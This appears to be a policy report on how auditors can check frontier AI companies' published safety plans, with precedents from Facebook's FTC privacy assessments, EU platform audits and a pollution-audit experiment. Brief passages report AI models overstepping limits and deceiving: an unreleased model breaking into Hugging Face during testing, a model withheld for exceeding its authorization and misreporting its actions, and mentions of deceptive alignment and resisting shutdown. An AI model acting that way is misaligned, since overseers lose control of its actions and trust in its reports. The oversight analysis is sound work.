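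OpenAI describes three tiers of biological and chemical capability. A model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. Experts could design different trials to measure this, but they would know what to compare the model with. OpenAI also says it decides in advance which evaluation scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. An auditor can ask for those scores, check that they were written down before the test, and ask an expert whether they make sense.

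Google DeepMind ties its recommended security levels to a scale from RAND, a research institute. Its "Security Level 2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. But the company adopts only the scale's goals, not its concrete measures, and introduces its own examples with "may include". A security expert could still test the company's defenses against the goals, but the result would be more open to dispute than a check against a list of required measures.

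Numbers don't always make a clause easier to check. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if AI progress runs at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling. An auditor would have to decide how to measure progress and how fast it would have been without that help. Anthropic revised this threshold in both April and July 2026 and admits that it has been difficult to define in practice.

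Thresholds that depend on judgment can still make a developer act. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first of the company's models to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and that it therefore needed stronger safeguards. The company had to act on that threshold even though nobody could have determined whether Astra had reached it by checking a date in a file.

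### Commitments that no evidence could show the company broke

In the simplest case, a plan presents something the company may do as something it does. If the plan says the company "may" consult outside experts, the company complies whether or not it consults any. Anthropic is more open about what it hasn't promised, describing the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments.

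Uncheckable release rules are harder to spot because they can sound strict. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce them. The company doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, and it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If it deploys a model, it has presumably judged the risk acceptable, so the deployment can hardly break the rule.

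Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The auditor can confirm that both approved the report, but the plan gives no standard for judging whether their decision was right. The promise to delay development "as needed" is even weaker, because it applies in only two situations. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

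Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical capability, but allows itself to use a lower one if it considers the security adequate for some other reason. One such reason is that its security matches what others apply to similar models. An auditor could try to check this, but the company gives it only as an example, so it is free to rely on a different reason. The company acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

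An auditor should still read the files behind such clauses. If OpenAI's staff had concluded in writing that a model's risk was unacceptable and the company released it anyway without new safeguards, the files would show a breach. But an auditor could not use such a clause to find a breach by a company that reached a careless conclusion and acted on it.

### A plan with 40 commitments

Suppose a company's plan can be split into 40 separate commitments. The auditor can check 14 of them, such as the deadline for a yearly review, from records. Another 11 require the auditor to judge the company's work against a stated benchmark. For example, the company might promise that testers will try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a well-funded criminal group would. The remaining 15 cannot be checked. The auditor's opinion can therefore cover 25 of the 40 commitments, or 62.5 percent.

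An audit can cover nearly two-thirds of a plan's commitments and still not test the company's release decisions. Suppose four of the 15 uncheckable commitments govern releases: the company will release a model only if the risk is acceptable, will hold one back when appropriate, will strengthen safeguards as needed and may make exceptions in unusual circumstances. Much of the rest of the plan exists to inform the release decision. The company could run every test on time, send the results to the right committee and release a model that had alarmed its own testers, and the auditor would still find that it had kept all 25 checkable commitments.

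In another company's plan, the 15 uncheckable commitments might be about supporting academic research and contributing to public debate, and the 25 checkable ones might include firm release rules. Coverage would again be 62.5 percent, but the auditor's opinion would be far more useful.

The percentage is also a poor guide to improvement. If the first company made its four release clauses checkable, coverage would rise to 29 of 40, or 72.5 percent. Clarifying four trivial promises would raise it just as much. The company could also raise coverage to 39 of 54, or about 72 percent, without promising anything new, by splitting in two each of the 14 commitments that the auditor can settle from records.

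The auditor should therefore publish the sorted list and start by saying whether it can be used to check decisions to release a model or halt its development. The auditor should also say that the 15 uncheckable commitments don't count as kept, because readers may take silence about a vague clause as a pass.

### What comparisons of plans measure

METR's comparison of twelve companies' plans helps identify subjects a plan leaves out. It records common elements without scoring their quality, so a company with a precise condition for holding back a release and one that will hold back releases "as needed" can both appear to have the same element. METR also used 2025 versions, and Anthropic has since comprehensively rewritten its plan.

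Reviews of individual plans get closer to what an auditor needs. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the stronger security level but calls the new governance section "thin" and objects that the company still relies on internal judgment. That section is a single paragraph that names no committee or officer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds OpenAI's 2025 document more sensibly structured than the previous version. Its main complaint about the safeguards is that OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be that they work, which makes the document less of a commitment.

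An auditor can also compare a plan with the list of risks it is supposed to cover. The EU Code of Practice requires capability tiers for each of its four named risks. OpenAI's published framework sets tiers for three of them but not for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". The published text is only a summary for EU purposes, so the auditor should ask whether the full version includes the missing tiers.

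### Whether developers need vague clauses

Companies have a serious reason to write loose plans. Anthropic argues that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a future model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough, and that a fixed list of controls for future models proved "overly rigid". Its first policy required comprehensive testing every three months, and the company found that this pushed teams to run frequent evaluations rather than better ones. It dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold because the science couldn't support such a precise figure. Looser rules are also convenient for the company, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it loosened them for that reason or because it had learned that the old ones worked badly. But an auditor who insisted on the old numbers would have enforced rules that the company's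 own researchers considered poor.

Loose rules are risky because a company can misjudge its own model. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20 percent to computing needs. An auditor could check the logs to see whether it was running, and the rule applies even when staff expect no trouble from the model.

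A company can also be specific about how it decides without giving up its freedom to decide. For example, it could replace "We will delay release as needed" with: "Before testing, the safety team will record the score that would worry it. If the model reaches that score, the release committee will get a written opinion from two outside experts. The committee may release the model against their advice, but must give the board its reasons within five days." The committee has as much power as before, and the company can choose a different score for every model. The auditor now has dates, names and documents to check, and can see whether anyone changed the score after the results came in.

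Some developers have already made commitments that an auditor can check. Anthropic normally lets two executives approve a Risk Report, but requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway. OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment. An auditor can check whether one of those conditions later occurred and what the company did about it, but can't say whether the reasoning was wise.

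Anthropic accepts that its flexible approach creates a problem, since developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, and suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this voluntarily until governments act.

Auditors will have trouble persuading developers to write more specific clauses, because precise promises expose a developer to penalties that it can mostly avoid with vague ones. An Illinois auditor can recommend better processes for compliance but can't make the company adopt a deadline. State officials may have more influence. Singer and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, say that one of the choices California has to make early in carrying out SB 53 is how detailed the plans should be.

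## How plans become lenient and how an auditor can tell

Illinois and California can fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, but not for writing a weak one, as long as the plan covers the required subjects. Each specific promise therefore gives the developer one more way to break the law.

### What a specific promise costs

Suppose Developer A promises to run ten named tests on every new model before release. This year it ran nine, because the outside laboratory that runs the tenth was fully booked. Developer B promises "appropriate testing" and ran four tests. The auditor has to record A's missing test as a deviation, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty. B conforms, because the auditor cannot show from B's plan that four tests were too few. Someone who read only the two audit opinions would think B was the more careful company, although A ran more than twice as many tests.

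Next year, A can avoid the problem by promising eight tests and still running ten. Its models would be just as safe, but the plan would no longer stop A from dropping two tests if a launch ran late.

The risk that a company will deviate from its plan grows with the number of specific promises in it. If the company has a 5 percent chance of deviating from any one promise in a year, and the deviations are independent, it has a 40 percent chance of at least one deviation with ten promises and an 87 percent chance with forty.

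The fines are small. Even for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the Illinois maximums of $1 million and $3 million are 0.2 and 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. If a fine that size is too small to make a company run an expensive test, it is probably also too small to make the company loosen its plan. The incentive to write loosely is likely to come more from a violation's other consequences, such as an investigation, bad headlines and material for private lawsuits.

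*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the Illinois audit but argues that it can fulfill its purpose only if developers publish concrete plans. The penalties give developers a reason to keep their plans vague. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Developer B's clean opinion would be a good example of this.

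### Forms of leniency and a test for each

The wordings in this table are invented.

| Form | Example | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | "Stronger safeguards apply once a model can design a new pathogen unaided." | Ask outside experts what harm a model just below the threshold could do, and check which safeguards it would get. |
| Vague verb | "We aim to test for dangerous capabilities." | Look for places where "will" in an earlier version became "aim to" or "may". |
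| Exception for competitors' conduct | "We may relax this rule if a rival releases a similar model." | Check whether the condition is already met today, and who decides that it is. |
| Narrow scope | "This plan covers models we offer to the public." | List every model the company trained or used that year and mark the ones the plan leaves out. |
| Self-granted waiver | "The head of safety may approve exceptions." | Count the requests and refusals, and check whether the person approving them was also responsible for the launch. |
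| Revision just before a commitment would bind | "Version 5 replaces version 4 from June 1." | Apply version 4 to the newest model and see whether it would have delayed the release. |

None of these tests proves that a company meant to be lenient. A high threshold may be right if weaker models add nothing to what people can already find online. A committee that approved all twelve waiver requests may have received only sensible ones. But the auditor can report the results as facts and ask the company to explain them.

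A plan can let a company waive safeguards without calling it a waiver. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. An auditor should ask how often leaders rejected a call for stronger safeguards and what the committee did about it.

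Exceptions that depend on competitors' conduct are more dangerous when several companies have them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, OpenAI added an exception in 2025, and Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if rivals' security is no better. If every company may relax its rules when a rival does, one careless release can loosen all of their plans. Companies know little about each other's internal safeguards, so when a company uses such an exception, the auditor should ask what evidence it had about its rival.

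A company can narrow a plan's scope by splitting it in two, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their separate legal documents. When OpenAI (2026) announced its version in May, it said the older *Preparedness Framework* would still cover internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. This fits the incentive argument, because a company that breaks a promise found only in a voluntary document is less likely to have broken the law. But OpenAI's own explanation is that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the law's computing thresholds. Google DeepMind kept a single document, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes. For the other two companies, an auditor should list every promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

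A company can also weaken its plan without changing its text, by cutting the staff who carry it out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. An auditor could check for such cuts by asking who did each of the plan's tasks at the start and end of the year.

### How to classify a revision

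An auditor can classify a revision by applying the old and new versions of the plan to the same model. The company loosened its plan if the old version is stricter, meaning it would have stopped the model or required stronger safeguards, and tightened it if the new version is stricter. A change can also be a correction, which replaces a rule that didn't work or makes the text match what the company would really do. One revision can contain all three kinds of change.

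### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, dropped that language.

It also weakened other commitments, as GovAI explains. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights went from an Anthropic commitment to an industry-wide recommendation. The company dropped its threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and with it the duty to explain how it had reduced such a model's risks to an acceptable level. The company also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

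Anthropic gave several reasons for the revision. It argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and could do less safety research. It also said that thresholds had proved hard to apply. Anthropic reports that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies end, stronger models exist. The company also cited RAND's view that the highest level of security is "currently not possible".

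The old rules had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it into costly safeguards or a pause. An auditor who enforced a strict threshold could therefore get a less honest assessment of the model.

By its own account, Anthropic revised a commitment before the commitment could bind, choosing to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels." It says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. An auditor would have found that leniency much harder to spot than an announced change.

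The old promise was also weaker than many readers thought. Starting with the policy's second version, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now trust no developer's promises.

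Anthropic's revision of its safety plan loosened the rules for future models and corrected a pledge that the company was unlikely to keep. It also tightened disclosure. Anthropic must now explain in its new Risk Reports why it went ahead with a model, and the reports must cover some models that it uses only internally. The company kept the safeguards it already had. GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably, because they prefer honesty about limits to promises that a company won't follow. That honesty is a good reason to trust the new text more than the old one, but it doesn't make the new plan more adequate, because an honest plan can still permit more risk.

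### OpenAI's revisions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had four risk levels, and the company said it wouldn't release a model above "medium". The April 2025 version has two levels, High and Critical, and allows OpenAI to deploy a High model once the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

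OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a category, saying it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that unconvincing. He acknowledged the argument that the two lower levels did little in practice, but thought they had helped people compare how dangerous models were.

The 2025 version loosened OpenAI's release rule and narrowed its list of risks, but other parts were stricter. OpenAI introduced Safeguards Reports, which describe how the company designs its protections and verifies that they work. It also gave prominent coverage to the risk that a model used inside the company pursues its own goals. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers this much better than the single sentence in the old version.

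On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting the framework again. The timing looks suspicious at first, but most of the document dated from 2023, and according to Constantin, the company thought it no longer fit the systems it was building.

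But OpenAI became stricter in practice while the old text was still in force. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. On September 1 it classified Astra as Critical under the old text. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that companies should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify this.

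Until OpenAI publishes the new text, auditors can't tell whether the 2026 rewrite loosens or tightens the plan. They should keep the 2025 text so they can apply both versions to the same model.

### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its plan since publishing the first version in May 2024. The second version, published in February 2025, addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). Version 3.0, published in September 2025, added harmful manipulation (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) also explained in more detail how it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

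In April 2026, version 3.1 raised the recommended security for misuse risks and introduced "tracked capability levels". These trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches the critical level, which directly addresses the problem of high thresholds.

These revisions tightened the plan, but some of the new rules are hard to enforce. The tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe", and the plan doesn't explain the difference. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also finds the new level for stealthy models vague, and unclear about which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. A company that can decide for itself when a new rule applies takes on little legal exposure by adding the risk to its plan.

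### Pressure to be stricter

Rivals can push each other to make their safety plans stricter. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy, according to Anthropic, and some companies later built filters against bioweapon requests like those Anthropic had developed to meet its standard. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can adopt them at a similar cost. One company's improvement can therefore raise another's obligations, which is the reverse of the usual exception for competitors.

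Staff can use a written plan to argue for safety work, and Anthropic credits its policy with making safeguards a launch requirement. Public scrutiny may also help, although its effect is harder to isolate. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside research groups would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Insurers could also ask for strict plans, although they have less reason to do so for catastrophes than for ordinary losses.

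OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against a simple incentive story. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions.

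The day before its developer conference, OpenAI announced that it was holding back Astra 6.1, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). These customers, unlike a hospital that demands faster security patches from its supplier, were pushing OpenAI to be less careful, but it kept to its decision.

Neither Ray nor Jackson connects the decision to a clause in OpenAI's published plan, and Jackson describes it as seemingly unilateral. If OpenAI had released the model, an auditor checking conformity might have found no deviation. A company that holds itself to a higher standard than its plan requires can lower that standard for the next model without breaking any promise. The auditor should therefore ask which scores OpenAI's "bar" required, when OpenAI set them and whether it applied the same ones to the next model.

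Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks it is naive to leave such choices to private companies, especially when trailing competitors have strong reasons to release quickly. The case supports both points. A company can choose to be cautious under real commercial pressure, but its decision on one model is weak evidence of what it will do next time or what its competitors will do.

### Whether fear of penalties explains the record

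The record doesn't show that penalties have made plans lenient. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, before any of the three state laws existed, and Anthropic's February 2026 revision changed a policy it calls voluntary. Anthropic blamed competition, poor measurement and the difficulty of acting alone, and OpenAI's new exception was about rivals. The separate legal documents best fit the argument about exposure, but they have other plausible explanations. The argument may matter more once Illinois auditors start looking for deviations in 2028.

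Anthropic's history suggests a different cause, which is that companies weaken promises when keeping them would soon set the company back. Anthropic risked little by promising a pause in 2023, when language models were essentially chatbots. A pause would have set it back far more in 2026, with models approaching the higher thresholds and rivals close behind. An auditor with limited time should therefore concentrate on the clauses that the company's next model is likely to trigger.

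Illinois requires a justification for each material change, which the auditor can compare with the emails, test results and meeting notes from the weeks before the change. If the company publicly says the science has changed but its staff discussed only how to avoid delaying a launch, the published justification may be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. That could violate the act even though the revision was lawful.

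## What happened when companies were audited against their own programs

Auditors have not yet published an audit of a frontier developer under the Illinois act, but for years they have checked other companies against programs those companies designed. In the closest precedent, an accounting firm assessed Facebook's privacy program every two years under a US government order. Auditors of large online platforms in the EU face a related problem, because the law sets the platforms' duties but often leaves unclear what they require. An experiment on pollution audits in India tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors.

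### Facebook's privacy program under the 2012 order

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged Facebook with letting outside app developers obtain information that users had restricted to a limited audience. According to a later FTC filing in the same case, *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, the settlement required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an independent third party assess it every two years for two decades.

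*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) cites a 2012 letter in which the FTC wrote that Facebook's auditor would have to certify that the company's controls had adequately protected users' information. But the order required only a program "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and Facebook's own privacy policy gave users few firm protections to enforce.

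Facebook hired PwC. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) said that its program consisted of nine assertions, which are management's statements about what the program does, and 61 controls supporting them. PwC wrote in its report that Facebook's management had developed these "company-specific criteria". PwC therefore compared Facebook's conduct with Facebook's own list, much as an Illinois auditor will compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own plan.

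### What PwC concluded for the Cambridge Analytica period

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained personal data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through an outside developer's app, which collected data on the friends of people who installed it. The collection took place between 2014 and 2016, according to *FOIA Cases*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group that requested PwC's assessments under public records law. Two of the assessments cover those years, one from February 2013 to February 2015 and the other from then until February 2017.

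PwC gave Facebook a favorable opinion both times. The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) reported that, for the later period, PwC concluded that the privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to provide reasonable assurance. When the scandal broke, Facebook had known for more than two years that the developer had passed the data on.

The government reached a different conclusion about the same program. In a 2019 complaint, which the FTC later summarized, the government alleged that Facebook had violated the 2012 order by misrepresenting how much control users had over their data and what it gave to third parties, and by failing to maintain a program reasonably designed to address privacy risks. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

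PwC's opinion may still have been correct, because all 61 controls could have worked as described without stopping an app from collecting data on its users' friends. The public versions of the reports are too heavily redacted for outsiders to tell whether PwC tested badly or tested a weak program well.

### The control that Facebook replaced

PwC did find one serious weakness, and Facebook's response shows the danger of letting companies write their own audit criteria better than the Cambridge Analytica case does. In its first assessment, in 2013, PwC tested Facebook's data-sharing partnerships with Microsoft and the BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, and found "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether the device makers followed its data policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). The public learned of this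 five years later from a letter Facebook sent to Senator Ron Wyden.

Facebook responded to the finding by replacing the control, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019). The original control required device makers to go through a certification process, but Facebook could show PwC little evidence that it checked the information they provided. The new control, used for the next two assessments, required device makers to agree to Facebook's data use policy. PwC tested this control and listed no exceptions.

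The auditor found a real problem and reported it to the regulator. Facebook resolved the finding by changing the control it had failed to meet. It could have improved its monitoring to meet the old control, but that would have cost more.

A frontier developer could do the same. If an auditor found that the developer hadn't checked whether its cloud suppliers protected model weights, the developer could amend its plan to require only that suppliers sign a security policy. In Illinois, it would have to publish and justify a material change, which offers some protection that the 2012 order didn't. An auditor could then apply the old clause to this year's conduct and report that the developer would have failed it.

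### How far the assessments relied on management

PwC conducted an attestation, an engagement in which an accountant gives an opinion on claims made by management. Gray warns that this can become circular, because the assessor may certify a program as reasonable on the basis of management's own assertion that it is. The assessor's test can be as weak as asking employees whether the assertion is true. A congressional staffer told MLex that assessors checked whether new employees sat through privacy training but not whether they followed the rules afterwards.

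In 2012 PwC also assessed Google, which had agreed to a similar order. Gray found that the Google assessment covered just seven points, such as whether the company had a written privacy program and employees working on it. PwC gave Google a favorable opinion too. The FTC nonetheless sued Google less than a year after the agreement, because *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the company was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. The assessments did not reveal either company's scandal.

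Hoofnagle (2016), a legal scholar, had already argued that the FTC's assessments were inadequate, and noted that accountants use "assessment" to mean a less intensive evaluation than an audit. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* instead defines an audit as measuring a company against predefined criteria, and an assessment as certifying that the company met a standard it set for itself.

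Whether an assessment was called an attestation or an audit probably mattered less than the criteria it used. Gray accepts that a sufficiently detailed attestation would look very much like an audit. The accounting profession already had detailed privacy criteria, the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles, but Facebook and Google used customized checklists instead, as the profession's rules allowed. Frontier AI has no equally detailed criteria, and the privacy cases suggest that writing them won't help much if developers can decline to use them.

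Gray also lists what the assessments appeared to leave out:

- They contained no map of where users' data went, without which an assessor can hardly tell whether it went astray.
- They didn't check executives' public promises about privacy, only the official privacy policy.
- They didn't discuss known violations. The public version of Google's first assessment covers the period of the Safari case but doesn't mention it.

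These omissions could make the criteria unsuitable under the accountants' own completeness test. But Gray worked from redacted copies, so some of the missing material may have been redacted. Gray had also moved from the FTC to DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. Facebook described the device-maker episode in its own letter, so that episode doesn't depend on Gray's reading.

The assessments were also narrow in scope. The FTC asked in 2015 and 2017 whether PwC had covered the companies Facebook had acquired, and PwC answered through Facebook, its client. In 2015, PwC said it had left out affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. An auditor of a frontier developer could face the same difficulty with a subsidiary that trains models under a separate plan.

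### What the 2019 order changed

Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted a much more demanding order, which took effect in April 2020. The order's text is attached to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019).

| Weakness of the earlier assessments | Rule in the new order |
|---|---|
| Facebook decided how closely to watch outside developers | Facebook must review, scan and test their compliance, at least once a year, and cut off those that don't certify it |
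| Facebook could swap one control for another between assessments | If Facebook revises a required safeguard during an assessment period, the assessor must evaluate the new one separately and explain the basis for it |
| An opinion could rest on management's assertions | No finding may rely primarily on them, and the assessor must explain why the evidence is sufficient |
| A favorable opinion could say little about weaknesses | The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses in the program |
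| Some affiliates were out of scope | The program and the assessments also cover WhatsApp |
| Facebook chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval | A committee of independent board members must also approve the choice, and Facebook can't remove the assessor without that committee's vote |

The order also requires Facebook to notify the assessor within 30 days of confirming that a developer misused the data of 500 or more users. Under that rule, Facebook would have had to tell PwC about Cambridge Analytica while PwC was preparing its 2017 report. Facebook must also record which safeguards it knew of but didn't adopt, and why, much like the statement of applicability in an ISO audit.

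The next assessor, Protiviti, was far more critical. In its first report, which covered six months from October 2020, it found the main foundations in place but also gaps and weaknesses that required "substantial additional work", according to the FTC. In 2023 the FTC cited the report when it proposed to bar the company, by then called Meta, from releasing new products until an assessor confirmed that the program had no material gaps.

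Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) called the proposal a political stunt, denied any violation, and objected that Protiviti's report covered only the first six months of a 20-year agreement. That objection is partly fair, since any large new program will have gaps at the start. But the report still gave the FTC much more to act on than PwC's had. Several things changed at once, including the assessor, the program and the rules on evidence, so nobody can say which change made the difference.

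The response to a frank report can also be slow. The FTC ruled in 2024 that it had authority to hold proceedings on changing the order. In November 2026, a lawyer for Meta was still arguing that only a federal court had jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

New Mexico took Meta to court over its public statements, which the assessments had largely ignored. In September 2026 a jury found 26 of 29 statements willfully deceptive, nine of them about the response to Cambridge Analytica (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*). A judge then ordered the company to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Illinois auditors have a reason to avoid PwC's omission, because they also check compliance with the act's ban on misleading statements.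 They could start by listing what a developer's executives have said about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts.

The Facebook record applies well to frontier AI on who writes the criteria, but less well on secrecy. Facebook's 61 controls were confidential. Gray quotes a security expert who compared certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar, and who wanted companies to publish the height. Frontier developers must now publish their plans, except for the parts they redact. However, the FTC received PwC's full reports, while Illinois officials are entitled only to a redacted copy.

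### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Unlike Facebook under the 2012 order, these companies don't write the duties they are audited against, but many of those duties are vague. A platform must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" way, and its measures against systemic risks, such as threats to elections, must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

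The European Commission's 2023 regulation on these audits requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels. It also requires the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. Suppose a platform aims to review 90 percent of reports within 24 hours. The auditor can test a sample against that target, but the law doesn't say whether 24 hours is timely. An auditor may reject the platform's benchmark as too weak, but then has to defend a different one with little outside support.

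For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The overall opinion therefore does little to distinguish a platform that failed one minor duty from one that failed many, and readers have to check the conclusion for each duty. The platform must respond to any recommendations within a month, either by adopting them or by explaining why it won't.

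Companies published the first DSA audit reports in late 2024. The DSA lets an auditor withhold a conclusion on a duty if the report explains why, and some auditors did so for duties that the Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, since the Commission might soon contradict them, but it left readers without an independent view of some of the most disputed conduct. A frontier AI auditor might be tempted to do the same if the Attorney General opened an investigation during the audit.

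Auditors in later rounds have had more official interpretations of the law to rely on. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. That December it fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who asked for data. Auditors can now cite the Commission's interpretation of those duties instead of the platform's. No Illinois agency is responsible for issuing such guidelines, although court cases brought by the Attorney General could eventually serve a similar purpose.

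The EU's disinformation code offers some evidence that companies cut back their commitments when an audit approaches. The code began as a voluntary agreement, and its signatories' commitments became subject to DSA audits in July 2025. Axios reported that in January 2025 Google told the Commission it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the change. Google said this kind of fact-checking wasn't appropriate or effective for its services, and it had resisted the idea earlier. The approaching audit may therefore not have caused the decision, but Google dropped the commitments before an auditor could test whether it was keeping them.

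### Randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

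They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a factory couldn't reward a favorable report.
- They sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements, without warning the auditor.
- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to the accuracy of their reports.

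The researchers also took repeat measurements at factories under the old system and found that 59 percent exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. Auditors had reported only 7 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

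Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. This evidence is unusually strong because random assignment rules out the possibility that cleaner factories chose better auditors. But it doesn't show how much each change to the audit system contributed, since the researchers introduced most of them together.

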